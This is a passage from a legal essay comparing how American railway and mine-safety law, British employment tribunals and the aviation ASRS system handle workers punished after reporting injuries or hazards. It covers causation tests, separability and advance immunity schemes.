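If she also proves the fourth, the railway must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the report. In many American retaliation claims, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext. Under the FRSA, the burden stays with the employer, as Judge Robert Sack explained in the Second Circuit's *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025). The railway must therefore prove it highly probable that it would have dismissed the conductor, not just that its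 rulebook allowed it to.

CSX, the railway in that case, argued that these stages apply only before the Department of Labor, and that an employee who moves her claim to a federal district court must prove but-for cause. The court in Sack rejected this argument, as had every other federal appeals court to decide the point. Under CSX's reading, the same claim would have faced a harder test merely because the department had not decided it within 210 days.

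### Murray, Ziparo and the other circuits

For years the federal appeals courts disagreed about what an employee had to prove at the first stage. The Eighth Circuit held in *Kuduk* (2014) that the employee needed evidence of "intentional retaliation", and the Seventh ruled similarly in 2018. The Third and Ninth did not require proof of motive. The Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board agreed with the Third and Ninth, and in *Riley* it called the Eighth Circuit's position "conclusory" and against the weight of precedent, as LexBlog's *Further Correcting Kuduk's Mischief* (2019) reported. The Second Circuit joined the Seventh and Eighth in 2020.

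In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a finance case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do not have to prove retaliatory intent. The Act uses the same AIR-21 procedure. Trevor Murray had won a verdict of nearly $1 million against UBS, but the Second Circuit threw it out because the trial judge had not told the jury that he must prove such intent. The Supreme Court wrote that employers should not base personnel decisions on protected whistleblowing, "not even a little bit".

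ASLRRA's *Donesky Legal Update*, a set of slides for short-line railways, says the Court used "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus. An employer can therefore break the law without hostility towards anyone. Suppose the conductor's manager likes her but dismisses her partly because her injury has worsened the depot's figures. Her report still contributed to the dismissal.

The Second Circuit set aside Murray's verdict again in February 2025, over a dissent by Judge Myrna Pérez in the *Murray v UBS Securities Appendix* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The appeal court held that the factor must actually have helped to cause the decision. Murray went back to the Supreme Court, and his lawyers argued in the *Murray Cert Reply* (2025) that this reading conflicts with eight other circuits and restores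 the intent requirement. The second complaint seems overstated, because a report can help to cause a dismissal without anyone feeling hostile about the report.

On 25 November 2025 Sack's court applied *Murray* to railways in the case of Cody Ziparo, a CSX conductor. The same court had held in 2021 that his complaint about false work records was protected. His two supervisors earned bonuses that depended on those records, but the conductors did not. Ziparo called the company's ethics hotline on 4 May 2016. CSX confirmed that the supervisors had told him to falsify entries and disciplined both. On 9 June a train hit a track switch that Ziparo had apparently left in the wrong position. A train coming the other way might have derailed. CSX dismissed him on 15 July.

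Sack held that Ziparo did not need evidence of motive, and that timing alone can be enough at the first stage if the dismissal follows the report closely. He also held that harassment can be retaliation in its own right if it might dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. Ziparo said one supervisor called him every morning to berate him, and a colleague said the same supervisor drove an hour and three-quarters to watch Ziparo work. The court sent the case back because a jury could reasonably decide that CSX had retaliated.

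*Ziparo* overrules contrary precedents only within the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, because one federal appeals court cannot overrule another. LexBlog's *A Guide for Railroad Whistleblower Claims* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the decision overrules all of them. The Ninth Circuit did not need to change its position, because it had already held in *Frost* (2019) that a report need only have played "a very small role".

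The law in the Seventh and Eighth Circuits is less clear. *Murray* did not overrule their railway cases by name, but those cases required employees to prove the kind of intent that the Supreme Court rejected as a requirement under the same procedure. A railway that now relies on them to require such proof has a weak argument. The Eighth Circuit's rule that timing alone is not enough is more likely to survive. Sack thought the rule made sense only if employees had to prove motive, but a court in the Eighth Circuit could reply that timing is often poor evidence of causation too, particularly if the employee made a serious mistake between the report and the dismissal.

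The effect of *Murray* goes beyond finance and railways. The National Law Review's *Following SCOTUS's Welcome Decision in Murray v. UBS Securities* (2026) lists a dozen other statutes to which the same reasoning could apply, including those for nuclear power, pipelines and food safety.

### When the report reveals the breach

The conductor can argue that, whatever the railway's motive, her report must have contributed to her dismissal, because the railway would never have known that she jumped without it.

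The Administrative Review Board accepted this kind of argument in *DeFrancesco v. Union Railroad* (2012). A worker reported that he had slipped on snow and ice. Managers then watched a video of the fall, looked up his past injuries and suspended him for unsafe conduct. The Board held that his report was a contributing factor in the suspension because it had set off the review that led to it. Lawyers came to describe the report and the discipline in such cases as "inextricably intertwined". The mine commissioners who upheld Consol's programme in *Swift* had rejected much the same logic.

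If a tribunal accepts the argument, the conductor passes the first stage automatically, and the outcome then depends on how the tribunal imagines events without her report. In a 2014 case, *Speegle*, the Board held that a tribunal must leave out both the report and "the facts logically connected" to it. Those facts arguably include the railway's knowledge of the jump. If they do, the railway would lose, because it would not have dismissed her for a breach it did not know about, however dangerous the breach was and however consistently it had dismissed others.

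In *Murray*, however, the Supreme Court told courts to "change one thing at a time" and consider an otherwise identical employee who had made no protected report. In this case, that employee would be a conductor who also jumped from the wagon. If the tribunal assumes that managers learned of the jump some other way, such as from a camera, the railway can win by showing that it dismisses everyone it catches jumping.

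The second approach is fairer to the railway because it compares workers who committed the same known breach. But no camera recorded the real conductor, and she could have kept her job by hiding how she was hurt.

Several appeals courts came to reject the intertwined argument. The Tenth Circuit held in 2016 that a BNSF employee could not succeed merely by arguing that the railway learned of his late reporting from the report itself. In 2017 the Eighth Circuit reversed an award against BNSF that included reinstatement and $50,000 in punitive damages. It considered the trial judge's reasoning flawed because he had relied on the chain of events from report to dismissal, according to Justia's *BNSF Railway Co. v. LABR* (2017).

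The Board itself gave up the argument on 25 November 2019 in *Thorstenson v. BNSF Railway Co.*, a decision by all its members, according to the Department of Labor's case digest (2022). Employees now had to show that their report was a proximate cause of the discipline, meaning a cause close enough to the result for the law to hold it responsible. Two months later the Eighth Circuit expressly rejected the idea that an injury report is linked to the discipline just because the employer learned of the misconduct from it, as Justia also reports. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in 2021 in the case about Yowell's late report.

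In its brief in Yowell's case, the US Department of Labor argued that when a report reveals misconduct, the chain of events from report to punishment does not by itself show that the report contributed to the punishment. An employee who did nothing wrong can still rely on that chain. If a railway suspended a worker after he reported being struck by a loose load, he would therefore have a stronger case than the conductor.

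In *Stephen Thorstenson v. Usdol*, three Ninth Circuit judges reversed the decision in which the Board had introduced its new rule, because the FRSA requires employees to prove only a contributing factor, not a proximate cause. They also found that Thorstenson could hardly have complied with BNSF's injury-reporting rule, so disciplining him for breaking it amounted to disciplining him for reporting. The Ninth Circuit (2020) marked the ruling as unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

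*FRSA Causation Standard*, an article by the law firm Shapero Roloff, describes the Ninth Circuit as the only circuit still supporting the intertwined argument. That is a lot to infer from a short ruling. Thorstenson had almost no way to obey the rule, whereas the conductor could have waited for the wagon to stop.

Sack used similar language about a different problem in *Ziparo*. CSX said the supervisors were angry with Ziparo for refusing to falsify records, not for complaining that the practice was unsafe. The Second Circuit found the refusal and the complaint too closely intertwined to separate at that stage, and warned that employers could otherwise escape liability by drawing such fine distinctions. But refusing to falsify records is not misconduct, and CSX did not learn of the switch error from Ziparo's complaint, so the ruling does not settle the conductor's argument.

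*Murray* gives her some support. The Supreme Court defined a contributing factor as something that has "a share in bringing about" a result, and her report fits that description, even under the Second Circuit's narrower 2025 reading. But if that is enough, a driver who crashes while drunk could also pass the first stage by reporting his own injury. The courts that rejected the argument had good reason to worry about such cases. As a middle course, a court could accept the report as a contributing factor but let the railway win at the second stage if it proves that it punishes the same breach equally when it finds out by other means.

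### But-for cause and the CalPortland case

If the conductor worked in a factory, she would probably have to rely on section 11(c) and prove that her report was a but-for cause. The report would not have to be the only reason, because an event can have several but-for causes. If the railway would have kept an employee who jumped but reported no injury, and also one who reported an injury but had not jumped, then both the jump and the report were but-for causes of the dismissal.

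The but-for test doesn't solve the problem of the hidden breach either. Under a literal reading of the test, the conductor's report was a but-for cause of the discipline, because managers would not have known about the jump without it. A court still has to decide whether to assume that they would have found out anyway.

In *Swift*, Melick judged Consol's motive by the Mine Commission's traditional test, under which the employer must prove that it would have acted anyway. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected this test in *Thomas v. CalPortland* and required the miner to prove but-for cause from the start. The older test remains in use elsewhere, as in *Hargis*, a 2024 case from Tennessee.

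The table assumes that the report played some part in the dismissal.

| Law | Who must prove what would have happened without the report | The employee wins if the tribunal thinks the chance of dismissal anyway was |
|---|---|---|
| FRSA | The employer, by clear and convincing evidence | Anything short of highly probable |
| Mine Act, the Commission's traditional test | The employer, on the ordinary standard | 50% or less |
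| Mine Act in the Ninth Circuit, and section 11(c) | The employee, on the ordinary standard | Less than 50% |

The two Mine Act tests lead to different outcomes only when the evidence is evenly balanced, in which case the traditional test favours the miner. This can easily happen if the employer kept no record of how it treated other people.

Robert Thomas worked on a CalPortland dredge. In January 2018 a federal inspector reported seeing him on a ladder over open water without a life jacket, and cited the company for a serious violation that could have killed him. CalPortland suspended Thomas, who had made safety complaints, and he then lost his job. Judge Miller ruled for him in 2018, but the Commission reversed her. After the Ninth Circuit adopted a harder test, she ruled for him again, and in March 2024 the Commission reversed her a second time.

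The Ninth Circuit then reversed the Commission in an opinion by McKeown and Forrest (2025), reprinted in the *Appendix* to CalPortland's Supreme Court petition. They held that the commissioners had substituted their own view of the evidence for Miller's, when they should only have checked whether enough evidence supported her findings. Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing that the Mine Act makes the Commission's findings conclusive in the appeal courts and that the commissioners had enough evidence for theirs.

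The Supreme Court refused to hear CalPortland's case on 20 April 2026, which ended the company's appeals. The refusal does not endorse the decision below, so other circuits remain free to reject the but-for test. In May, in *Order to Reinstate Order to Pay*, the Commission's Judge Paez (2026) ordered the company to reinstate Thomas and pay him $300,405.82 in lost wages and benefits, plus $185,410.31 for his legal costs. On 31 August 2026, more than eight years after Thomas began litigating, Paez refused to reopen the evidence on damages and ordered the company to pay for the years since 2022 as well, in the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order on Remand*.

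### The evidence that decides cases

Employers seldom admit that they punished someone for a report, so most cases depend on circumstantial evidence. The Board's list of such evidence in *DeFrancesco*, which Sack recommended to trial judges, includes timing, uneven enforcement of rules, changing or false explanations, other signs of pretext, hostility to the report, and a change in managers' attitude after it. The Ninth Circuit used a similar list in *Thomas* and added the employer's knowledge of the protected activity.

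Courts have set no fixed limit on how long after a report discipline can come and still have its timing count as evidence. The Second Circuit has accepted gaps of several weeks to several months, and Ziparo lost his job a little over two months after his hotline call. Timing is weak evidence in the conductor's case, though, because her managers learned of the injury and the breach on the same day. Even a railway with no interest in punishing reports would have acted soon afterwards. The timing would be stronger evidence if her supervisor had watched her jump, said nothing, and brought a charge only after she reported the injury.

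How the employer treated colleagues is usually better evidence. CSX had dismissed only six (35%) of 17 other employees whom it had charged with violations similar to Ziparo's. Because it kept most of them, it is hard to call it highly probable that CSX would have dismissed Ziparo without his complaint.

CSX replied that in 2016, the year in question, it had dismissed four of five such conductors. If those five were among the 17, it had dismissed only two of the other 12. CSX may have become stricter, or its lawyers may have picked the year that looked best. Sack left the choice of period to the jury. Even four out of five is weak support for near-certainty, because one different decision would lower the rate to 60%. In *Kuduk*, by contrast, the railway won at this stage with undisputed evidence that it enforced its policy consistently.

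The parties also argue about which colleagues are comparable. Thomas pointed to one who had not worn a life jacket while indoors on a boat. Bumatay thought this quite different from standing on a ladder over open water, and he was surely right. McKeown and Forrest instead relied on Miller's finding that Thomas's supervisor, Dean Demers, had committed similar violations. That is a better comparison, although no inspector had caught Demers.

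The best comparison for the conductor would be with colleagues who jumped from moving wagons and landed safely, but whose jumps managers still found out about. If the railway looks for jumpers only after an injury, there may be no such colleagues. Their absence would hurt the conductor's case under section 11(c), but under the FRSA it hurts the railway's, because the railway has to prove what it would have done.

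An employer's explanation can also count against it. Demers drafted a dismissal letter that CalPortland sent to Thomas, supposedly by accident, and the company then treated Thomas as having resigned. Miller also thought the company had rushed its investigation. However, a poor explanation does not always prove retaliation, because a manager can be unfair for reasons unrelated to a report. According to the Department of Labor, the Board held in *Wevers* (2019) that an employer's failure to justify a disciplinary charge was not enough on its own to link the charge to a railway worker's injury report.

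Tribunals consider everyone who influenced the decision, not just the person who signed the letter. The two CSX managers who heard Ziparo's case and dismissed him had shown no hostility, though there was evidence that they knew of his complaint. But one of the supervisors he had complained about presented the case against him, and the other stated that this supervisor would watch an employee he wanted to get rid of and let the violations build up before saying anything. A fair-minded manager deciding such a case would see a list of genuine violations without knowing why someone had compiled it.

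CSX also asked the court to defer to its honest belief that the dismissal was justified. Sack refused, because an honest belief does not prove what CSX would have done without the complaint. The same reasoning could help a worker whose manager sincerely but wrongly thinks she invented an injury. If he dismisses her for what he believes is a false report, the report is the reason for the dismissal, and under *Murray* she does not have to show that he meant her harm. Sack's case did not involve a disputed injury, so a railway could still argue that this reasoning does not apply.

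### The Union Pacific order

OSHA investigates these claims before any judge hears them. OSHA's *US Labor Department finds Union Pacific Railroad wrongly terminated employee for reporting* (2026) announced on 6 March that the agency had ordered the railway to reinstate the Union Pacific conductor who had reported an injury only to the company. The railway must also pay more than $315,000 in back pay, interest, compensatory and punitive damages, and legal fees.

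The order shows how much a railway can owe for one dismissal, but, like the finding against CPKC, it can be challenged at a fresh hearing. OSHA needs only reasonable cause to believe that a railway broke the law to issue a preliminary order. OSHA's announcement omits the railway's stated reason for the dismissal and its treatment of other staff. If Union Pacific said that the employee had broken a safety rule, a judge would probably decide the case on those two facts.

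## Separating the report from the conduct in British tribunals

If the conductor who broke her wrist worked for a British railway, she could claim that it had dismissed her for whistleblowing, and the railway would answer that the reason was her jump from a moving wagon. British tribunals settle such disputes by looking for the employer's real reason, and they let an employer separate a report from conduct connected with it if the distinction is genuine. Lawyers call this separability, and employers have used it to defeat claims even by whistleblowers who had done nothing wrong.

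### Detriment and dismissal

The Employment Rights Act 1996 provides separate claims for dismissal and for detriment, such as a warning or a lost bonus. Section 47B forbids a detriment "on the ground that" the worker has made a protected disclosure. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that an employer breaks this rule if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how it treated the worker, as the barrister Keira Gore (2011) explains in *Causation in whistleblowing cases*. Under section 103A, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it. The same tests apply to health and safety claims for detriment under section 44 and dismissal under section 100.

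The dismissal test can be harder to meet than the American but-for test. The conductor's jump and her report may both be but-for causes of her dismissal. But if the jump mattered more to her managers, the report was not the principal reason, and her whistleblowing claim fails.

The worker must first show that she made a protected disclosure and suffered a detriment or dismissal. Section 48(2) then requires the employer to show the ground for a detriment, and section 98(1) requires it to show the reason for a dismissal. An employee with less than two years' service generally has to prove the whistleblowing reason herself, though the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for cutting that period to six months. The ordinary civil standard of proof applies to both sides. If the tribunal disbelieves the employer, it may, but need not, infer that the disclosure was the reason.

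From 2018, employees could avoid the stricter dismissal test by claiming for the dismissal as a detriment. In *Timis v Osipov*, the Court of Appeal let a man sue two directors for the detriment of dismissing him. His employer was insolvent, so the directors were his only realistic source of compensation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court Restores Order In A Landmark Whistleblowing Decision* (2026). An employer could also be liable for such a detriment.

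The Supreme Court closed this route on 2 December 2026, in joined cases against the companies Wicked Vision and Barton Turns. Ian Rice's employer said it had made him redundant, and Miss Treadwell's said she had performed poorly. Both employees said they were dismissed for their disclosures. The court held unanimously that a dismissal is always the employer's act, even if a colleague makes the decision, so an employee can challenge it only as an unfair dismissal.

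Employees can still bring detriment claims for treatment before a dismissal, such as a suspension or a flawed investigation. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Whistleblowing* (2026) adds that compensation for earlier bullying can cover effects that continue after the dismissal, such as anxiety. A worker who is not legally an employee can challenge the end of her contract as a detriment, so she faces an easier causation test than a dismissed employee does.

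| | Detriment | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Employees and other workers | Employees |
| Part the disclosure must have played | More than a trivial influence | Sole or principal reason |
| Who can be liable | The employer and individual colleagues | The employer |
| Compensation for injury to feelings | Yes | No |
| Reinstatement, or pay until the tribunal decides the case | No | Yes |

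### Proving a danger and complaining badly

Separability began with cases about trade unions. In *Lyon v St James Press* (1976), the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) protected two employees who had secretly recruited union members, but said that "wholly unreasonable, extraneous or malicious acts" might not be protected. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), Lady Justice Simler traces the later cases. In one, a shop steward disparaged his employer at a recruiting meeting. He went too far, but the Court of Appeal still protected him because some exaggeration is normal at such meetings.

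*Bolton School v Evans* (2006) concerned Michael Evans, an IT teacher who thought his school's new computer system was insecure. To prove it, he disabled some of the network's service accounts from a pupil's computer. He had obtained permission, according to Daniel Barnett Employment Law's *When is disclosure not disclosure* (2006). The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned and claimed constructive dismissal. He argued that the school had punished him for revealing a breach of its data protection duties, while the school said the warning was for hacking.

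The Court of Appeal ruled for the school. Lord Justice Buxton gave "disclosure" its ordinary meaning, so the Act protected Evans when he told the school about the weakness but not when he broke in to demonstrate it. The case summary *Bolton School v Evans* quotes his finding that the school gave Evans the warning for "irresponsible conduct". A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, so the Act did not require Evans to prove his point. But an employer may ignore a report until someone demonstrates the problem. The ruling is harsh on a man who had permission, but protecting every test would also mean protecting one that brought down the school's network.

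In *Martin v Devonshires Solicitors*, a discrimination case, a law firm dismissed an employee who had made serious false allegations of sex and disability discrimination against its partners. She was mentally ill and would not accept that the allegations were untrue, and medical advice suggested that her disruptive behaviour would continue. Mr Justice Underhill, in the EAT, accepted that the firm dismissed her because of the likely disruption and not because she had complained.

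He gave clearer examples of separable conduct, such as threatening violence while making a genuine complaint, or insisting on making it by ringing the managing director at home at 3 am. He also warned that people often complain in unreasonable ways. If an employer objects to ordinary intemperate language or inaccuracies, tribunals should normally treat that as an objection to the complaint itself. Martin's own conduct was much harder to separate from the complaints than the 3 am call, because the firm largely feared more complaints.

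### Persistent and blameless whistleblowers

The EAT went further in *Panayiotou v Kernaghan* (2014), saying that separating a report from the conduct around it was not limited to exceptional cases. Panayiotou, a police officer in Hampshire, had reported racism and the poor treatment of crime victims, and an investigation largely supported him. Dissatisfied with the response, he kept campaigning, which took up a great deal of managers' time. He was also off sick for long periods. The force eventually dismissed him, officially over an outside business interest. The tribunal found that the force had acted because of his relentless campaigning and his absence, not his disclosures, and the EAT upheld the decision.

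This result is awkward for anyone whose employer does too little about a danger. The first report is protected, and a second report containing information can be protected too, but the employer may be able to discipline the person for refusing to drop the matter. Some limit is necessary, because an employee could otherwise pursue a settled complaint full-time, but here it was applied to Panayiotou, who had been largely right.

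The three nurses in *Fecitt* were also right when they reported that a colleague at their walk-in centre was exaggerating his qualifications. He kept his job, and relations among the staff broke down as the nurses continued to press the matter. The NHS trust redeployed two of them and removed the third. The tribunal criticised the managers but accepted that they had acted because they saw no other feasible way to end the conflict.

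The nurses argued that the conflict and their disclosures were "inextricably inter-linked", much as workers have argued on American railways. Lord Justice Elias rejected this argument. He said that treating an innocent whistleblower badly "cries out for an explanation", and that tribunals should be sceptical of the employer's explanation. But if a tribunal was wholly satisfied that the disclosure had not influenced the employer, it had to decide the case on that basis.

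Under *Fecitt*, hostile colleagues can harm a whistleblower without making the employer liable for moving her. If they make a ward unworkable, the employer may find it easier to move her than to discipline ten colleagues. Parliament partly addressed this in 2013 by making both workers and their employers liable when workers retaliate against a whistleblowing colleague, but employers can still move the whistleblower to restore order.

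### Kong and the head of legal

Ling Kong was head of financial audit at the British arm of Gulf International Bank, and her appraisals were excellent. In October 2018 she warned that the bank was using a contract template designed for lending between banks in deals with companies that were not banks. Jenny Harding, the head of legal, had overseen the arrangement and had already deleted much of Kong's draft audit report. When Kong questioned her understanding of the issue, Harding walked out and slammed the door.

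Kong wrote in an email the next day that she had no concern about Harding's integrity, but that the legal team's question about the template reflected on the team's "legal awareness". The tribunal thought the email conciliatory. Harding complained to colleagues, refused mediation and said she could no longer work with Kong. The bank dismissed Kong six weeks after the argument.

The tribunal found that Kong's disclosures had materially influenced Harding's treatment of her, but that Kong had brought her detriment claim too late. It called the dismissal "wholly unfair" but rejected the whistleblowing dismissal claim, because the three senior people involved in the decision had acted mainly on Kong's personal criticism of Harding. Kong therefore won only her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal, for which the law capped compensation, whereas compensation for whistleblowing dismissal has no cap.

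The Court of Appeal upheld this in 2022. Simler wrote that separability is a label for a step in finding the employer's real reason, not a rule of law. The conduct does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, and the test is what the decision-makers genuinely thought of it, even if the tribunal takes a more favourable view. Kong could have explained what was wrong with the template without commenting on Harding's awareness. Simler added that employers will rarely be able to rely on the upset or criticism that comes with almost any disclosure.

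Protect, a whistleblowing charity that had intervened in the case, called the ruling worrying in *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022). It objected that an employer could now dismiss someone who had raised concerns reasonably if it found her manner objectionable. Protect had asked the court to treat conduct bound up with a disclosure as separable only if it was wholly unreasonable or amounted to serious misconduct. Simler answered that the Act is about the employer's actual reason, and a bad-tempered employer may really have dismissed someone over a mild remark.

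She was probably right about the Act, but the tribunal's own findings give reason to doubt the bank. Kong and a colleague, Mr Sutton, had clashed before. He had accused her of deceit and shouted at her, and neither lost their job. The tribunal thought the quarrel with Harding was different because Harding was so upset, and Harding was reacting partly to the disclosures. The decision-makers also hadn't looked at what led up to the quarrel, which helped to show that the disclosures had not motivated them. On this approach, managers who never read a whistleblower's report can have a better defence than managers who do.

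### A reason hidden from the decision-maker

Harding took no part in the decision to dismiss Kong. Normally a tribunal considers only the reasons of the people who made the decision, which would let a hostile manager get a whistleblower dismissed by misleading them.

The Supreme Court dealt with this in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019). Kamaljeet Jhuti, a new employee in a sales unit, told her line manager that a colleague seemed to be breaking the rules on customer discounts. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation and then set targets that made her look incompetent. Royal Mail asked another manager to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was off sick and never met this manager. The manager believed the line manager's account and dismissed her in good faith for poor performance.

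The court treated the disclosure as the principal reason for the dismissal anyway. If someone above the employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed for one reason but hides it behind an invented one, and the decision-maker adopts the invented reason, the tribunal should disregard it and rely on the hidden one.

The rule did not help Kong, even though Harding was above her in the hierarchy and had wrongly described Kong's criticism as an attack on her own integrity. The tribunal found that Harding was genuinely upset and that her wording had made no difference. *Jhuti* therefore covers a manager who invents a performance problem, but not necessarily one who sincerely overreacts to a report and passes that reaction on. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, an employee cannot avoid this problem by suing the colleague for the dismissal, although she can sue over the colleague's earlier conduct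 if she does so in time.

### What makes a separate reason credible

Almost any disclosure criticises someone, so an employer can nearly always find fault with its tone, timing or judgement. A tribunal will more readily believe that the employer acted because of the employee's conduct, and not the report, if the employee could have made the same report without that conduct. Evans could have described the weakness without disabling any accounts. An employee who reports a missing machine guard would find it much harder to avoid implying that the supervisor should have noticed.

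The employer's earlier behaviour is often better evidence than its explanation at the hearing. Mondaq's *Can Two Negative References For A School Caretaker Amount To Whistleblowing Detriments?* describes a case in which a headteacher had raised concerns with HR about a site manager's conduct, but the school took no action. The site manager reported fire risks and defective emergency lighting, and later resigned. The headteacher then answered "strongly disagree" to nearly every question on a reference form. The tribunal said it had never seen such a comprehensively negative reference. If the site manager's work had been that bad, the school would presumably have acted sooner.

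Performance concerns that predate the report help an employer, but do not settle every claim. Hempsons' *Case Study* describes an accountancy practice that already doubted Ms Bibescu's performance when she discovered that a subcontractor reviewing her work had once been disqualified as a director. The practice dismissed her in 2020. A tribunal rejected all her claims, but in 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the detriment claim to a new tribunal, according to Employment Cases Update's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Ltd t/a Jenner's [2026] EAT 30*. Poor work can be the main reason for a dismissal even if a disclosure influenced how managers treated the employee beforehand.

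An employer's defence is also stronger if it took the report seriously. Gulf International Bank kept Kong's findings in the final audit report, which gave its British business the worst rating it had received. This is some evidence that the bank was not trying to suppress them. The evidence would have been stronger if the people who dismissed her had looked into what she said.

### Bonus deductions and absence points

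Suppose unstable racking falls on a warehouse worker and breaks her wrist, and she reports it. Her report should qualify as a protected disclosure because the racking also endangers other people. Her employer pays £500 a quarter to anyone with no recorded injury, and it withholds her payment. A detriment is anything a reasonable worker would or might consider to be to her disadvantage, so losing the £500 clearly counts. Points that bring her closer to a warning probably count too.

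The employer will say that it withheld the money because of the injury, as Consol argued at Dilworth Mine. A tribunal would want to know whether workers also lose the bonus when the employer learns of an injury from a supervisor or a camera. If they do, the injury looks like a genuine, separate reason. If the payroll department counts only the injury forms that workers hand in, handing in the form triggers the loss, and it is hard to see how the report could have had only a trivial influence.

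The leading cases are about individual managers' decisions, so it is less certain how a tribunal would treat a rule that payroll applies automatically. Payroll staff may have no view about the worker's report, so the best substitute for a motive would probably be the rule's condition and any evidence of why the employer chose it.

An absence-points scheme is easier to defend. If the worker misses four days and receives four points, the employer can say she would have received the same points if she had broken her wrist at home. Her case would be stronger if managers usually waived points for work injuries but refused after she complained about the racking.

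If an employee's reported injury costs her team of ten their bonuses, the other nine probably have no whistleblowing claim, because they disclosed nothing. If they retaliate against her, however, she can bring detriment claims against them and the employer.

### Schemes that only deter

Sections 47B and 103A both protect a person who "has made" a disclosure. A worker who hides a broken wrist to keep a £500 bonus has made no disclosure, and her employer has not penalised her, so she cannot use the Act to challenge the bonus, even if many of her colleagues are also hiding injuries. The Act has no equivalent of the Mine Act's ban on interference. Even a worker who wins a detriment claim gets only a declaration and compensation, whereas Judge Miller could order Murray Energy to withdraw its bonus plans.

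Section 43J comes closest to a general ban. It makes void any term of an agreement that purports to prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. A bonus term that required silence about accidents would be void. A term that stopped the bonus after an injury probably would not be, because the worker remains free to report if she accepts the loss.

The government is consulting until 8 January 2027 on reforms that include a possible duty on larger employers to maintain "appropriate and effective" whistleblowing procedures, perhaps with civil penalties, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). Depending on the duty's wording, a regulator might be able to object to a bonus that discourages reports before anyone has lost money by reporting. Littler Mendelson's summary lists no change to the causation tests. A review of the law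 published in July 2025 included reversing the burden of proof among its suggestions, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. Reversing the burden could help someone like Rice or Treadwell, but not a worker who never reports.

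## Promising limited immunity before anything is reported

The conductor who jumped from a moving wagon has to decide whether to report her broken wrist without knowing what will happen to her if she does. That may depend on which court hears her case and on how the railway treated others who jumped. Aviation regulators have tried to reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance which mistakes they will not punish if people report them.

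They learned the value of such reports from a crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

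The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Leniency for people who own up is an older idea. Prospect, a British trade union, quotes a notice that it says dates from the production of Hurricane fighters in 1940. The notice promised leniency for a fault "revealed voluntarily" and warned of serious consequences for concealing one. In the formula for when employees benefit from hiding a fault, the factory was lowering B, what an employee loses by reporting, and raising P, the penalty for concealment.

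### A report to NASA

Suppose a pilot sets the wrong altitude and descends 600 feet too low, which breaks a federal rule. No other aircraft is nearby. She submits an ASRS form online or by mail. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next.

1. Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. These reports go out with the names still on them.
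2. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. Her name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to her. NASA keeps no copy, so the strip is her proof that she reported.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people in the report. It adds the reports it has chosen for fuller analysis to a public database and destroys the originals.

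The pilot then has two kinds of protection. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use her report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports, and said in 2021 that NASA had never breached the reports' confidentiality. This protection covers even a deliberate violation if it was not a crime and caused no accident.

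The FAA may still hear about the descent from air traffic control. It can then investigate and find that she broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
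- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The 10-day limit is more lenient than a railway's same-day deadline, because the period can start when she notices the mistake. Under the five-year condition, she will rarely get the waiver twice in that time, since the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. She can still send NASA as many reports as she likes.

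Suppose there is a 10% chance that the FAA will learn of the descent from someone else, and a suspension would cost her $10,000 in pay. Staying silent then costs her $1,000 on average, whereas reporting costs her no pay if she meets the conditions. Murray Energy's miners lost money by reporting, but for this pilot a report works like free insurance against losing pay. Even a pilot who does not qualify for the waiver loses nothing by reporting, because the FAA never sees her name. Crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA asks people not to report them to ASRS.

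The ban in 14 CFR 91.25 applies to the FAA but not to the pilot's airline. NASA keeps her report confidential from the airline, but the airline can still discipline her if it learns of the descent another way.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) gives 11,992 for June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent almost half of those, flight attendants 2,022 and mechanics only 289. ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976. NASA also runs a similar scheme for American railways with their regulator, the FRA.

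### A committee at the airline

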